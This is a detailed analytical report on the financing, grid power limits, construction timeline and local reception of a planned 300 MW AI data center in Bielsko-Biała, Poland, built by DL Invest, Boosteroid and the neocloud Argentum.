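None of these prices includes GPUs. Microsoft's contract with IREN, which does include them, costs $9.7 billion over five years for about 200 MW, or $9.7 million per MW a year. At that rate, $2.5 billion would pay for about ten months of GB300 computing at 300 MW.

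### Which reading fits best?

The $2.5 billion best fits a construction budget. If the 300 MW is grid power, construction should cost $2.3 billion to $2.7 billion, which puts the announced figure in the middle. DL Invest also describes the $2.5 billion as the estimated value of a development program, which is consistent with this reading. If the 300 MW is IT load, the budget looks at least $700 million too small. Cheap land and DL Invest acting as its own contractor could make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

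DL Invest's June presentation offers some further support. It labels €2.6 billion "real estate and data center". That is about $3 billion, or $10 million per MW over 300 MW, which is close to the cost of building in Madrid or Dublin. However, the figure may cover the company's whole portfolio.

The $2.5 billion could also plausibly be rent, which fits the joint announcement on Boosteroid's site, where it is given as the value of the agreement. At the prices for large sites, it would cover all 300 MW for roughly four to ten years. An estimate based on a landlord's costs is similar. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the price of a building over its life, including a return for investors, at about 13% of the construction cost each year. At $11 million per MW to build, that is about $1.4 million per MW a year, and $2.5 billion would cover all 300 MW for six to eight years.

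A 20-year lease on the full 300 MW would bring in only $125 million a year, about 4% to 5% of the cost of the building. No landlord is likely to accept that, which effectively rules out such a lease. A long lease on part of the site remains possible. For example, 82 MW for 15 years at CBRE's price for the four cities would come to about $2.5 billion. But this match is weak evidence for this reading, because the length and capacity are both unknown and many combinations would give the same total.

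The figure could instead be the price of a first batch of chips. At IREN's price, $2.5 billion would buy about 86 MW of GB300 systems, or roughly 39,000 GPUs. The 86 MW is close to the site's planned opening capacity, and the GPU count fits the companies' figure of "tens of thousands". But Argentum would buy its GPUs from a server maker, and its partners in this deal are a property developer and a gaming company. The companies' wording also makes this reading unlikely, because they attach the $2.5 billion to the full 300 MW and their announcement mentions GB300 systems only as "future deployments".

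The $2.5 billion cannot be the cost of a complete 300 MW data center with its chips, which would be at least $8.5 billion. It is also too small to be what customers would pay to use a full site's GPUs for several years. If it is the cost of the building or the rent, Argentum still has to find the money for the chips. At IREN's price, 47,000 GPUs would cost about $3 billion, and enough to fill the whole site would cost $6.2 billion to $8.7 billion.

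## Can the site supply 300 megawatts, and when?

The site probably cannot supply 300 MW with its present connection. The old factory in Bielsko-Biała came with an 82 MW substation, which is enough for the 50 MW or so of computers that DL Invest and Boosteroid were planning before Argentum joined. Anything much larger needs more power from the grid, and none of the companies' announcements describes an agreement to get it.

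### The engine plant

The site is the former FCA Powertrain Poland factory, which made car engines. Its owner, Fiat Chrysler, merged with Groupe PSA in 2021 to form Stellantis, which later decided to close the plant. Production stopped in the spring of 2024. In October 2024, DL Invest signed a conditional agreement to buy the property for about €25 million, according to Property Forum's *DL Invest buys huge brownfield in Bielsko-Biała*. The sale depended on the Polish treasury and the Katowice Special Economic Zone both declining their right to buy it first.

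DL Invest got 52.8 hectares of land, a production and warehouse complex of 270,000 square meters, a railway platform and good road access. Other businesses already operated on the site, and DL Invest said it wanted to keep working with them. Property Forum described the property as a good location for manufacturers and logistics companies. It mentioned the 82 MW substation only as one of the site's utilities and did not mention data centers.

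The substation now looks like one of the most valuable parts of the purchase. An engine plant runs furnaces, compressors and thousands of machine tools, so it needs a much stronger grid connection than a warehouse. The factory halls may also be useful because they had to support heavy machinery, and a full rack of GPUs weighs more than a tonne. DL Invest's purchase price was about 1% of the €2.3 billion figure now given for the Argentum project.

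### How the capacity figures changed

When DL Invest and Boosteroid announced their joint venture in November 2025, they described a network of data centers around Europe (Oladimeji, 2025, *DL Invest Group to Develop Data Centers in Europe*). Data Center Dynamics put the original plan for Bielsko-Biała at 20 MW. By early February 2026, the plan for the site had grown to more than 50 MW, with the potential to reach 200 MW in the long term, according to WBJ's *Silesian developer to spend a billion dollars on one datacenter project* (2026). Two weeks later, Property Forum's *DL Invest Group signs JV with Boosteroid for data centres* (2026) gave almost the same numbers and specified that they referred to IT load.

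The table lists the later figures. Its third column shows the peak power the site would draw from the grid if each figure is IT load, using Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses.

| Date | Stated capacity | Peak grid power if that is IT load | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 20 MW | 28 MW | Data Center Dynamics |
| February 2026 | At least 50 MW, later about 200 MW | 70 MW, later 280 MW | Property Forum |
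| March 2026 | 82 MW, then over 200 MW, eventually 1,000 MW | 115 MW, then over 280 MW, eventually 1,400 MW | DL Invest Group |
| May 2026 | 300 MW | 420 MW | Reuters |
| August 2026 | About 50 MW in the first stage | 70 MW | Baxtel |

Some of the figures describe the first stage and others the finished campus, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first-stage figure has stayed at around 50 MW since February, apart from the 82 MW in March. The long-term figure rose from 200 MW in February to 300 MW in May, with a gigawatt given as a distant ambition between those dates.

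The August figure matters most because it came three months after the Argentum deal. If the new customer had changed what the partners planned to build first, the first stage should have grown. Instead, it was back at 50 MW, which suggests that the deal added later stages and left the first largely unchanged.

### What does the 82 MW measure?

In March, DL Invest Group wrote that the site would launch with 82 MW of "IT capacity". The figure is almost certainly grid power, mislabeled. It matches the capacity of the factory's substation, which Property Forum had reported as 82 MW before anyone proposed a data center there. At peak, 82 MW of computers would need about 115 MW from the grid, more than that substation can deliver.

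At the same ratio, 82 MW from the grid would support about 59 MW of IT load, though an efficient liquid-cooled building might support 65 to 70 MW. The planned first stage of 50 MW would need about 70 MW at peak, leaving 12 MW for the other companies on the site and some margin. The earlier, lower figure of 50 MW therefore fits the equipment well, and the engineers are probably working with it. It would power roughly 22,000 GB300 GPUs, so the first stage would barely meet Argentum's claim of "tens of thousands".

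Baxtel describes the substation as a 110/15 kV installation belonging to the plant. It takes electricity from the regional network at 110,000 volts and lowers it to 15,000 volts for distribution around the site, where smaller transformers lower it again for the machines. Tauron Dystrybucja, which distributes electricity in much of southern Poland, owns the surrounding network. DL Invest Group also gives 82 MW for Bielsko-Biała in its list of data center sites. The rest of that entry is copied from another property's description and names the wrong substation, so it adds no technical detail.

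These sources agree, but they may all be repeating a number that came from the plant's owner. Confirmation from Tauron would be worth more, because "82 MW" could mean several things:

- It could be the combined rating of the transformers. Substations like this usually have at least two, so that one can take over when the other fails. If two transformers add up to 82 MW, the site can count on only about 41 MW during a failure, which is too little for a 50 MW data center at full load.
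- It could be the connection capacity, the maximum that Tauron has agreed to make available at that point in the network. This would be the most useful meaning for DL Invest.
- It could be what the factory was once entitled to draw. Large customers reserve a certain amount of power and pay for it whether or not they use it, so a plant on its way to closing has a good reason to reduce its reservation. DL Invest would then have to ask for some of the power back.

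In its May statement, reprinted in EuropaProperty's *DL Invest and Boosteroid partner on major European AI infrastructure platform*, DL Invest called the power "secured", which suggests the second meaning. In an interview on its website, the company refers to a "dedicated grid connection". Neither phrase specifies how many megawatts the agreement with Tauron covers or how firm the supply is.

### Getting from 82 to 300

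The campus would need more than three and a half times the power the substation can deliver if the 300 MW refers to power from the grid, and about five times if it refers to IT load. The 47,000 GPUs that Argentum has reportedly agreed to deploy would draw about 146 MW at peak, which is also more than the present equipment can supply.

More transformers would solve only part of the problem. A single 110 kV line typically carries roughly 100 to 200 MW, and a data center needs a spare path in case one line fails. A 300 MW campus would therefore need several strong 110 kV lines or a direct connection to the transmission network, which state-owned PSE operates at 220 kV and 400 kV. The grid would also need enough generation to supply a load that hardly falls at night.

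A campus drawing 300 MW around the clock would use 2.6 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.5% of Poland's consumption. At 1 GW, it would use 5%. These shares assume that Poland uses about 175 terawatt-hours a year, a figure implied by a comparison in Rzeczpospolita's *Opór wobec centrów danych. Coraz więcej Polaków mówi „nie”* (2026).

DL Invest is fairly open about the power risk. In the interview, Leszczyński listed power availability as the first risk and said that building in modules would let the company match its spending to the power it could get. In March, the company attached a warning about the grid to its 1 GW ambition but not to the second phase of more than 200 MW, although that phase alone would need at least two and a half times the substation's capacity.

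A large customer in Poland goes through roughly these steps to get more power:

1. The customer applies for connection conditions, stating how much power it wants, where and by when. For a 110 kV connection it applies to the distribution company, here Tauron. For a higher voltage it applies to PSE.
2. The grid company commissions a study of what the new load would do to the network. Engineers model whether lines would overload or voltages would drop, including when another line is out of service. A load of hundreds of megawatts also affects the transmission network, so Tauron would have to involve PSE.
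3. The grid company issues the conditions, which list the equipment each side must build. It can also refuse, if the network lacks the capacity or the connection would not make economic sense.
4. The two sides sign a connection agreement with a price and a timetable. The conditions lapse if the customer waits too long.
5. Both sides design and build their parts. A new line needs a route, permits and the right to cross other people's land. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive.
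6. The grid company tests the installation and switches it on, often in stages.

The first four steps can easily take a year for a large load, and the fifth varies most in length. In Poland, for example, the energy services company DB Energy (2024) won a contract to obtain connection conditions for a planned data center, 1911 Data Centre, and to build the station where power would enter the site. The price was 39.2 million złoty, or about €9 million, and the work was to take 23 months from the customer's order. The 23 months don't include any delay before the order or any strengthening of the public network beyond the site.

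That example also shows what DL Invest gained by buying a factory. For the first stage, it can skip much of this process, or at least start from existing equipment. For the rest of the 300 MW, it is in much the same position as other developers who want a large connection. Connection conditions for 200 or 300 MW would be decisive, and a signed connection agreement would be better still. DL Invest may already have one of these documents, since developers often keep them private while they negotiate. But DL Invest often publicizes an 82 MW substation, so it would have a strong incentive to mention a 300 MW agreement as well.

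### Could the site make its own electricity?

Some developers elsewhere avoid waiting for the grid by installing gas turbines or engines next to the data center. Leszczyński did not mention this in the interview, but spoke of "scalable grid capacity" and possibly adding energy storage. Batteries can cover short peaks or a brief interruption, and a grid company may approve a slightly larger load if a site has them, but they have to charge from the same connection. Every data center also needs backup generators, but these are normally for emergencies, and running them all day would raise costs and require different environmental permits.

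Solar panels could not supply all the power for a project of this kind, although DL Invest Group advertises data centers "100% powered by green energy", with solar panels. The largest solar farm on its list, at another site, has a peak output of 30 MW. In Poland's climate, a farm that size averages 3 to 4 MW over a year and produces almost nothing on a December afternoon. DL Invest could buy renewable electricity from elsewhere under contract, as many data center owners do, but that electricity would still arrive through the grid connection.

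In its March text, the company asks Poland to build new, stable power sources faster, improve the transmission system and find ways to lower energy costs for large digital projects. These requests suggest that it expects to buy its electricity from the grid.

### DL Invest's other sites

The partners could also spread the 300 MW over several places, a possibility that Leszczyński's plural "data centers" in the interview with Berłowski left open. DL Invest Group lists four other properties that it considers suitable:

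| Site | Stated power | State of the substation | Nearby generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psary, near Katowice | 100 MW | Undergoing modernization | 460 MW power plant 2 km away |
| Mierzęcice, near Katowice airport | 100 MW | Apparently in service | 30 MW solar farm |
| Siewierz, north of Katowice | 100 MW | Under construction | 15 MW solar farm |
| Teresin, near Warsaw | 50 MW | Undergoing modernization | None listed |

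Together with Bielsko-Biała, these sites have 432 MW on paper. The three 100 MW sites are all in the northern part of the Katowice area. Combined with Bielsko-Biała, they would reach 300 MW of grid power without larger connections. The four sites would support about 270 MW of IT load, so they would fall short if the 300 MW refers to IT load.

The stated power is hard to interpret here too. The substations at Psary and Mierzęcice are named after the nearby villages of Sarnów and Pyrzowice, which suggests that they belong to the public network and serve other customers. If so, 100 MW is the substation's total capacity, and DL Invest's share could be much smaller. A power plant two kilometers away is a good sign, because the network around it has to be strong, but being close to it does not entitle the site to any electricity.

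Splitting the project across several medium-sized sites would also change what Argentum could sell. Those sites would be good enough for inference, but a customer training one very large model would prefer all the GPUs on one campus, where the links between them are shortest.

Baxtel describes Siewierz, one of the other sites, as part of the joint venture with Boosteroid, with a plan to turn some of the commercial space there into modular data centers. It lists the site as planned, with no construction yet. In the March text, expansion instead means growing Bielsko-Biała beyond 200 MW and opening similar centers in other countries.

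### What has happened on the ground

After the deal, Cloud Dosage reported that Boosteroid had confirmed work was already under way. This probably meant design and preparation, because Leszczyński said in his interview that concept and design work would finish in 2026 and construction of the first phase would follow. Baxtel reported that the authorities issued permits in September 2026 to demolish and convert buildings at the plant, which fits that order. By then, residents of Bielsko-Biała had protested in the streets.

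These permits are the latest reported milestone, and they are progress because DL Invest has moved from announcements to specific buildings. But they cover an early stage of the work, in which the owner clears some structures and adapts others, and they do not bring any more electricity to the site. It is also unclear from Baxtel's entry which buildings they cover. DL Invest has other tenants there, so some of the work may be unrelated to computing.

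Baxtel still lists the data center as planned rather than under construction. Data Center Map's *DL Invest Bielsko-Biała* also lists it as planned, with a capacity of 50 MW and completion in 2028. This second listing provides little independent confirmation, since its details match the February announcement and its street address differs from the old factory's. The address could be another entrance, another DL Invest property or a mistake.

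The plan for the interior is more settled. The partners intend to convert existing halls and cool the chips with liquid, which runs through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to equipment outside. Pumping liquid takes less energy than blowing cold air through a hall, so more of the 82 MW, the site's main constraint, can go to the computers. The conversion still requires a lot of new equipment, including pipework, switchgear, batteries and generators, and little of the old engine-making equipment will be of use.

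### A date for 50 MW and a date for 300

The only completion date comes from February, when Leszczyński told reporters that the Bielsko-Biała project, then a 50 MW data center, would be finished by 2028. The date has been repeated since, but he did not promise 300 MW by 2028.

The first stage could plausibly open in 2028. The land, halls and substation exist, and the design was due to be complete by the end of 2026. If main construction starts in early 2027, the builders would have one to two years to finish. That is a normal pace for a project of this size, though rather tight for a company building its first data center. Late electrical equipment could push the opening into 2029.

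The full 300 MW will almost certainly take longer. If DL Invest applied for a larger connection when it signed the Argentum deal in May 2026, the study and agreement take a year, and construction takes two years, as in DB Energy's contract, the extra power would reach the site in mid-2029 at the earliest. If the grid companies have to build new high-voltage lines, the early 2030s are more likely. These dates are rough, and they would be sooner if DL Invest applied before May 2026.

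Such a gap would affect the hardware as well as the schedule. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so whoever fills the later halls will probably not buy GB300 systems. Newer racks tend to draw more power, and DL Invest would have to design the cooling and cabling before it knows the machines' requirements.

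## Can Argentum pay for the chips?

Argentum almost certainly cannot pay for the chips from its own funds, and by early December 2026 it had not announced a loan large enough to buy them. The 47,000 GPUs in its reported agreements would cost about $3 billion at IREN's price, and filling the whole campus would cost $6.2 billion to $8.7 billion. In October 2025, Argentum was trying to raise $20 million to $25 million from investors. It would have to cover most of the difference with chip-backed debt, which is secured on GPUs and on the contracts of the customers who rent them.

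### How chip-backed debt works

The process starts with a take-or-pay contract. For example, an AI company might agree to rent several thousand GPUs for five years at a fixed price. The neocloud then creates a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, only to own those GPUs and hold that contract.

The vehicle borrows most of the price of the chips. In return, the lender gets first claim on the hardware and on the customer's payments. Once the chips are running, the customer's monthly rent goes toward running costs and the loan, and the neocloud keeps whatever is left.

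Using a separate company means that creditors of the neocloud's other projects cannot easily seize these chips. It also means that the lender may have no claim on the rest of the neocloud if this project fails. Lenders who want such a claim ask the parent company for a guarantee. Sobko told theCUBE that Argentum borrows at the project level instead of on its own balance sheet. Because Argentum was founded in 2025, a guarantee from it would not add much.

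The chips keep losing value because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. Lenders therefore want to be repaid well before the hardware is obsolete. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, assumes in its accounts that its equipment lasts six years, but the loans it guarantees run for about four and a half, according to Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of company filings, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026).

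One of those loans is DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion "delayed draw term loan" that CoreWeave arranged in August 2026. CoreWeave can draw the money in stages as it needs it. The effective interest rate is 11%. The lenders cover 70% of the cost of the GPUs, and CoreWeave repays them monthly from February 2027 to July 2031.

If CoreWeave draws the full loan, it can buy about $3.7 billion of GPUs but must supply $1.1 billion of that itself. With 54 equal monthly payments, it would pay about $61 million a month and $3.3 billion in all, including $700 million in interest.

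If the customer went bankrupt after two years of payments, CoreWeave would still owe about $1.6 billion, or 43% of what the GPUs cost. Based on CoreWeave's estimate that GPUs last six years, the hardware would still be worth 67% of its original price, so the lenders could recover everything by selling it. They would lose money only if the GPUs sold for less than 43% of that price, which could happen if many neoclouds failed at once and had to sell theirs too. CoreWeave's $1.1 billion would absorb the first losses, which is why lenders insist on a contribution from the borrower.

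The interest rate has a fairly small effect on the monthly payment because the borrower repays the principal so quickly. The payment would be $56 million at 7% and $67 million at 15%. A neocloud with weak credit can survive a high rate if its customers pay. Its bigger problem is finding a lender and raising the 30% that the lender does not cover.

### Which contracts has Argentum signed?

A lender would look first at Argentum's customer contracts. The published totals have grown very fast.

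| Date (2026) | Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27 | SiliconANGLE | More than $1.5 billion | Business closed "in recent weeks", reportedly about 10,500 GB300s |
| May 15 | Reuters | About $2.5 billion | The 300 MW deal with Boosteroid and DL Invest |
| June 23 | Barron's | About $7.8 billion | Agreements to deploy about 47,000 GB300s across 300 MW |
| July | Sobko, on theCUBE | More than $10.5 billion | Contracted revenue |
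| October 27 | Unnamed source, in Sriram | More than $12 billion | Contracted revenue |

The three specific amounts, from April, May and June, add up to $11.8 billion. This is so close to the October total that someone may have added them to get it. But the sum is only right if the three deals are separate and all bring Argentum money, and neither condition seems likely.

Barron's figure may already include the April contracts, since it covers several agreements and Argentum had signed those contracts only weeks earlier. The figure is also for a 300 MW project, the same size as the Polish one. The May and June figures are therefore probably for the same data center, one from the landlord's side and the other from the customers' side.

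Without the May deal, the named contracts total $9.3 billion if the April and June deals are separate, and $7.8 billion if they overlap. That leaves $2.7 billion to $4.2 billion of the October total unexplained. Argentum may have signed other customers without announcing them, which is common in this business. In June, SiliconANGLE cited several industry sources who said the signed contracts might exceed $10 billion, but Argentum would not confirm its full backlog.

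None of this money is revenue yet. Argentum earns it only as it delivers computing, which it can't do with GPUs in an unfinished building. Argentum has also quoted much larger figures for its "pipeline", the business it hopes to win. It put the pipeline at $50 billion in April and $180 billion in July, when Sobko expected $300 billion by the end of the year. Customers can express interest in buying the same capacity from several suppliers, so a lender would give the pipeline almost no weight.

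### Is the May deal revenue or a cost?

The $2.5 billion best fits the cost of construction or rent, neither of which would be revenue for Argentum. Argentum appears to be a tenant, since the joint announcement posted by Boosteroid describes a colocation arrangement and Sriram refers to the data center that Argentum "secured" in Poland.

DL Invest also expects to be paid. According to EuropaProperty's *DL Invest Group announces strategic expansion into digital infrastructure*, the company planned to earn rent from its data centers and income from subscriptions and long-term contracts for computing capacity. Argentum will probably keep much of the computing income if it supplies the GPUs, but the rent would still go to DL Invest and the joint venture.

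At least one of the deal values Argentum has announced is a cost. The $630 million in the Kyndryl agreement that Sugue described is the price of data center capacity.

The main evidence that some of the $2.5 billion could be Argentum's income is DL Invest's statement in EuropaProperty that Argentum is the operator, since the joint venture might be paying it to run the machines. But an operator's fee would be a small part of the value of a 300 MW project, so even then most of the sum would not be Argentum's revenue.

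### What are the customers paying?

The April contracts work out to about $143,000 per GPU and the June contracts to about $166,000. Comparing these amounts with rental prices depends on how long the contracts last, and Argentum has said only that they are "multi-year". The table therefore converts each amount into dollars per GPU per hour for three possible terms, assuming customers pay for every hour.

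| Contracts | Revenue per GPU | Three years | Four years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: $1.5 billion, 10,500 GPUs | $143,000 | $5.40 | $4.10 | $3.30 |
| June: $7.8 billion, 47,000 GPUs | $166,000 | $6.30 | $4.70 | $3.80 |
| June, if $2.5 billion of it is the May deal | $113,000 | $4.30 | $3.20 | $2.60 |

The most plausible term for the customer's contract is five years. Lenders want the contract to last at least as long as the loan, and recent chip-backed loans run for more than four years.

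Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN is a useful comparison because it also covers GB300s. Microsoft agreed to pay $9.7 billion for enough capacity for roughly 90,000 GPUs, or about $2.50 per GPU per hour. At $3.80, Argentum's customers would pay about 50% more, though market prices may have moved since Microsoft and IREN signed their contract in November 2025.

A premium of that size is believable. Microsoft buys in bulk and is about as safe as customers get, while a young AI company has less bargaining power and may not survive for five years. Higher interest explains only a little of the gap. On a loan covering 70% of the hardware, paying 11% interest instead of 7% adds about 12 cents an hour per GPU. Most of the premium would cover the risk that the customer defaults and any extra service that Argentum provides.

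The table's last row assumes that Barron's total counts both what customers will pay and what Argentum will pay for the site. The total is for "agreements", which could include both kinds. Customers would then pay about $2.60 an hour, close to Microsoft's price, but that would be surprisingly low for customers with weak credit.

### Would the project make money?

At $3.80 an hour, the project should be profitable. The next table applies the terms of CoreWeave's loan to 47,000 GPUs costing $3 billion, funded by a $2.1 billion loan and $900 million from other sources. It uses CBRE's price for large customers in four European cities and the electricity cost from Epoch AI's American model.

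| Item | Per year | Per GPU per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Customer payments | $1,560 million | $3.79 |
| Loan payments | $590 million | $1.44 |
| Space and cooling for 104 MW | $210 million | $0.51 |
| Electricity | $60 million | $0.15 |
| Left over | $700 million | $1.69 |

Argentum would have to pay its staff, taxes and the companies that manage the clusters out of the $700 million. Polish electricity probably costs more than the estimate in the model, though even doubling that estimate would not change the result much. Paying rent on all 300 MW from the first day would reduce the surplus more. The rent would be about $600 million a year, leaving a surplus of about $300 million.

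The costs in the table add up to about $2.10 per GPU per hour. If a customer disappeared, Argentum would need to rent its GPUs to someone else for at least that much. This would be easy at Microsoft's price of $2.50. It could be much harder in 2030, when the GB300 will be several generations old and the loan will still have a year or more to run.

### The $5 billion talks

In October, Argentum was in talks to borrow $5 billion from a major private credit firm to buy chips, two people familiar with the matter told Sriram. Private credit firms lend money from investors such as pension funds and insurers, and often accept risks that banks avoid. One of the people said the loan would pay for additional chips for the Polish data center, for customers without investment-grade ratings. These are companies that rating agencies either consider more likely to default or do not rate.

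Neither Argentum nor a lender had announced an outcome by early December. A loan this size can take months to negotiate, so the lack of an announcement is not in itself a bad sign.

If the lender covered 70% of the cost, $5 billion would support about $7.1 billion of hardware, within the $6.2 billion to $8.7 billion needed to fill the entire campus. Argentum would have to get the other $2.1 billion or so from shareholders or customers.

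But the site is far from ready for that many chips. Even if Argentum added nothing, the $5 billion would buy about 78,000 GPUs. They would draw around 240 MW from the grid at peak, three times what the existing substation can deliver. The planned first stage of 50 MW needs only about $1.5 billion of GPUs.

A lender would therefore probably release the money in stages, as CoreWeave's lenders do. If Argentum borrowed all $5 billion at once at 11%, it would owe $550 million a year in interest, even while the chips sat unused until a building was ready. So news of a $5 billion loan would not mean that $5 billion of GPUs were on their way to Bielsko-Biała.

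The description of the customers is also hard to reconcile with DL Invest's claim of a hyperscale customer, since hyperscalers have excellent credit ratings. Both accounts could still be true if the hyperscaler is taking one part of the site and smaller customers are taking another.

### Who can still borrow?

The talks came at a bad time for neoclouds. On October 25, SpaceX CEO Elon Musk wrote on X that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds.

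Musk had an interest in describing the market this way, because SpaceX could borrow when others could not. The next day, it secured $40 billion of debt from an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to pay for chips. Musk credited SpaceX's investment-grade rating and its income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. His description of the market was broadly right but too sweeping.

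Nebius, a large neocloud based in Amsterdam, borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi in the same month. The loan is weaker evidence against Musk than it seems, because it was a 364-day bridge, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A bridge loan is short-term debt that the borrower is expected to replace soon with longer-term debt. Nebius took one while participants in the high-yield bond market, where riskier companies borrow, were waiting for the American midterm elections to pass. Argentum could not safely buy chips this way, because the loan would come due before the Polish site had earned anything.

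Nebius had borrowed on much better terms in July, when it raised $775 million against GPUs that were already running, at about 6.8% interest and with repayment due by October 2030. *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an investment-grade customer's contract backed the loan and that lenders offered far more than Nebius needed. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lambda, another neocloud, raised about $1 billion in August for chips that Microsoft will lease.

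The rates on these and other deals, most of them from Cape Fear Advisors, follow the strength of whoever is expected to pay.

| Borrower | Interest rate | What the lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, $775 million | About 6.8% | Contract with an investment-grade customer, working GPUs |
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion | 7% | Contract with Meta |
| SpaceX, lease of up to $51.3 billion | 8.28% | SpaceX's own investment-grade credit |
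| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion | 11% | CoreWeave's guarantee, GPUs |
| Fermi | 12.3% to 16.9% | Turbines and other equipment |

Fermi, at the bottom, is developing a power and data center campus whose only agreement with a tenant is a non-binding letter of intent. Argentum's interest rate would probably fall between the rates on CoreWeave's guaranteed loan and Fermi's loan. Argentum says it has binding customer contracts, which Fermi lacks, but its customers are weaker than Meta and it has no large business to support a guarantee. A rate of 11% to 15% seems a reasonable guess, and the project could afford it on the figures above.

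A lender is unlikely to ask Argentum to pay a smaller share upfront than SpaceX does. Under the final lease terms SpaceX filed on December 4, it has to pay 15% of the cost of each batch of equipment before the lessor buys it, even though all three major agencies rate SpaceX investment grade. That would be about $7.7 billion on the full lease.

Financing for several weaker borrowers had stalled by the end of the year. Banks agreed in September to lend $3.1 billion to ZanKore, an Indonesian project, but missed their October target for passing the loan on to other lenders. Nscale, the neocloud that is renting a large site in Texas, was due to receive $1 billion from Nvidia around November 16, but neither company had confirmed the payment by December 5. Lenders were still financing chips, but they were choosing projects backed by a strong company.

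### What does Super Micro's backing amount to?

For Argentum, the large company that reports usually mention is Super Micro. Sriram calls Argentum "Super Micro-backed", and SiliconANGLE uses similar words. Neither gives an amount or explains what form the backing takes, and the possibilities differ enormously in value:

- **Shares.** Super Micro may have bought a stake in Argentum. Given how little Argentum was trying to raise in late 2025, an early stake could have cost only a few million dollars.
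- **Credit.** Super Micro could deliver servers and let Argentum pay later. This would help with the upfront money, but the debt would still be there.
- **A resale guarantee.** Super Micro could promise to buy the hardware back at a minimum price. SiliconANGLE mentions a "residual value floor" as a normal part of loans like these, without naming who would provide it for Argentum.
- **A promise to rent.** A supplier can agree to pay for capacity that the neocloud fails to sell, which protects lenders if customers leave.

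In reports, an investor's "backing" usually means that it owns shares, so that is the most likely meaning here. This kind of backing would protect a lender the least, because shareholders have no duty to repay a company's loans.

Supermicro also has limited cash to spare. In June, it announced plans to raise $7 billion by selling shares and similar securities so it could buy components for AI servers that customers had already ordered (Supermicro, 2026). *Supermicro Announces $7 Billion Financing Plan* (Chowdhry, 2026) puts those orders at $39 billion. Supermicro would therefore find it hard to deliver $3 billion of servers and wait years for payment.

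Nvidia has gone much further. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies because it supports both them and the demand for their services. Dina (2026) reported in *Huang* that Nvidia was also in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had failed to list on the stock market. Even Nvidia's help does not guarantee a loan. ZanKore's delayed financing depends partly on Nvidia agreeing to take unsold capacity, and the two companies had not finished negotiating the terms.

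Backing from any supplier has the same weakness. Super Micro sells servers, so it gains when Argentum buys more of them, and its shares rose on the day of the Barron's report. Its support shows that it wants Argentum to succeed, but it isn't an independent investor's judgment that Argentum will. If demand for AI computing fell, Super Micro's sales would fall too, and it would be least able to help when Argentum needed it.

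Sobko told theCUBE that Argentum has no preferred brand of chip or server and buys from whoever can meet its deadline. This gives Argentum some protection if Super Micro delivers late, but also gives Super Micro less reason to take large risks for Argentum.

### Does signing customers first solve the problem?

Argentum's best argument is that it plans to sign customers before it buys chips, whereas many infrastructure companies have ruined themselves by building first and looking for customers later. A power plant with a long-term buyer for its electricity can borrow cheaply even if its owner is small, because lenders can see where the money will come from. Argentum wants lenders to treat GPUs the same way. If it does sign a take-or-pay contract before each purchase, it won't own billions of dollars of chips that nobody has agreed to rent.

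The approach could also help cover the upfront cost. SiliconANGLE reported that customers often prepay 15% to 25%. If that is a share of the contract value, prepayments on the $7.8 billion of agreements would bring in $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion before the chips arrive, more than the $900 million the example loan leaves uncovered. If it is a share of the hardware cost, prepayments would bring in $450 million to $750 million, and Argentum would need other investors for the rest.

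However, Argentum may want to use the same cash to fund construction. In SiliconANGLE's *Capital stack financing accelerates AI deployment* (2026), Sobko said that many developers have sites with power but cannot raise the money to build. He said Argentum gives them cash upfront, which cuts a wait of 12 to 18 months to a few months. If that cash comes from customers' prepayments and goes to DL Invest for the building, Argentum can't also spend it on chips.

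A take-or-pay contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. A startup that has promised $500 million over five years may go bankrupt in the second, leaving Argentum with whatever it can recover in bankruptcy court. Customers without an investment-grade rating are also the least likely to have hundreds of millions of dollars to prepay. Argentum could reduce this risk by spreading the chips across many customers in different industries, but AI startups tend to depend on the same investors, so several could run out of money at the same time.

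Argentum's own reports of bank support are hard to assess. In April, *Argentum AI picks Rafay for GPU software orchestration* (Salivio, 2026) reported that Blackstone, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs backed the special purpose vehicles that finance each deployment. In May, the company was still discussing financing with banks. In July, Sobko said that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were leading a roadshow, a series of meetings where a company pitches to investors. Banks earn fees for arranging roadshows and do not have to lend their own money. If the three firms had already committed billions of dollars in April, Argentum would have had less need to seek $5 billion elsewhere in October.

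The first stage in Bielsko-Biała is a more realistic test than the full campus. At IREN's price, 22,000 GPUs would cost about $1.4 billion, of which a lender might cover $1 billion. A 15% prepayment on contracts at the June price would bring in about $550 million, more than the roughly $420 million Argentum would still need. Neoclouds raised loans of around $1 billion several times in 2026, though usually when they had a customer like Microsoft. Argentum could plausibly do the same if it has one strong customer, or if enough of its weaker customers can pay in advance.

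## What do residents and Polish authorities say?

Some residents of Bielsko-Biała oppose the data center because they fear for their water, electricity and jobs. DL Invest replies that the project is an opportunity for the region, and the national government broadly supports the industry. The residents have a stronger case on jobs than on water. Their fear about water is probably exaggerated if the site uses dry cooling, though DL Invest has not confirmed that it will.

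### The dispute in Bielsko-Biała

In August, WP Wiadomości's *AI nas wykończy, tylko inaczej niż myślimy* (2026) described local fears of a "beast" that would devour the city's water, electricity and jobs. Rzeczpospolita reported that residents protested in the streets during the summer, as did people in Domiechowice, a village near Bełchatów in central Poland. It is unclear how many people protested in Bielsko-Biała or who organized the protests.

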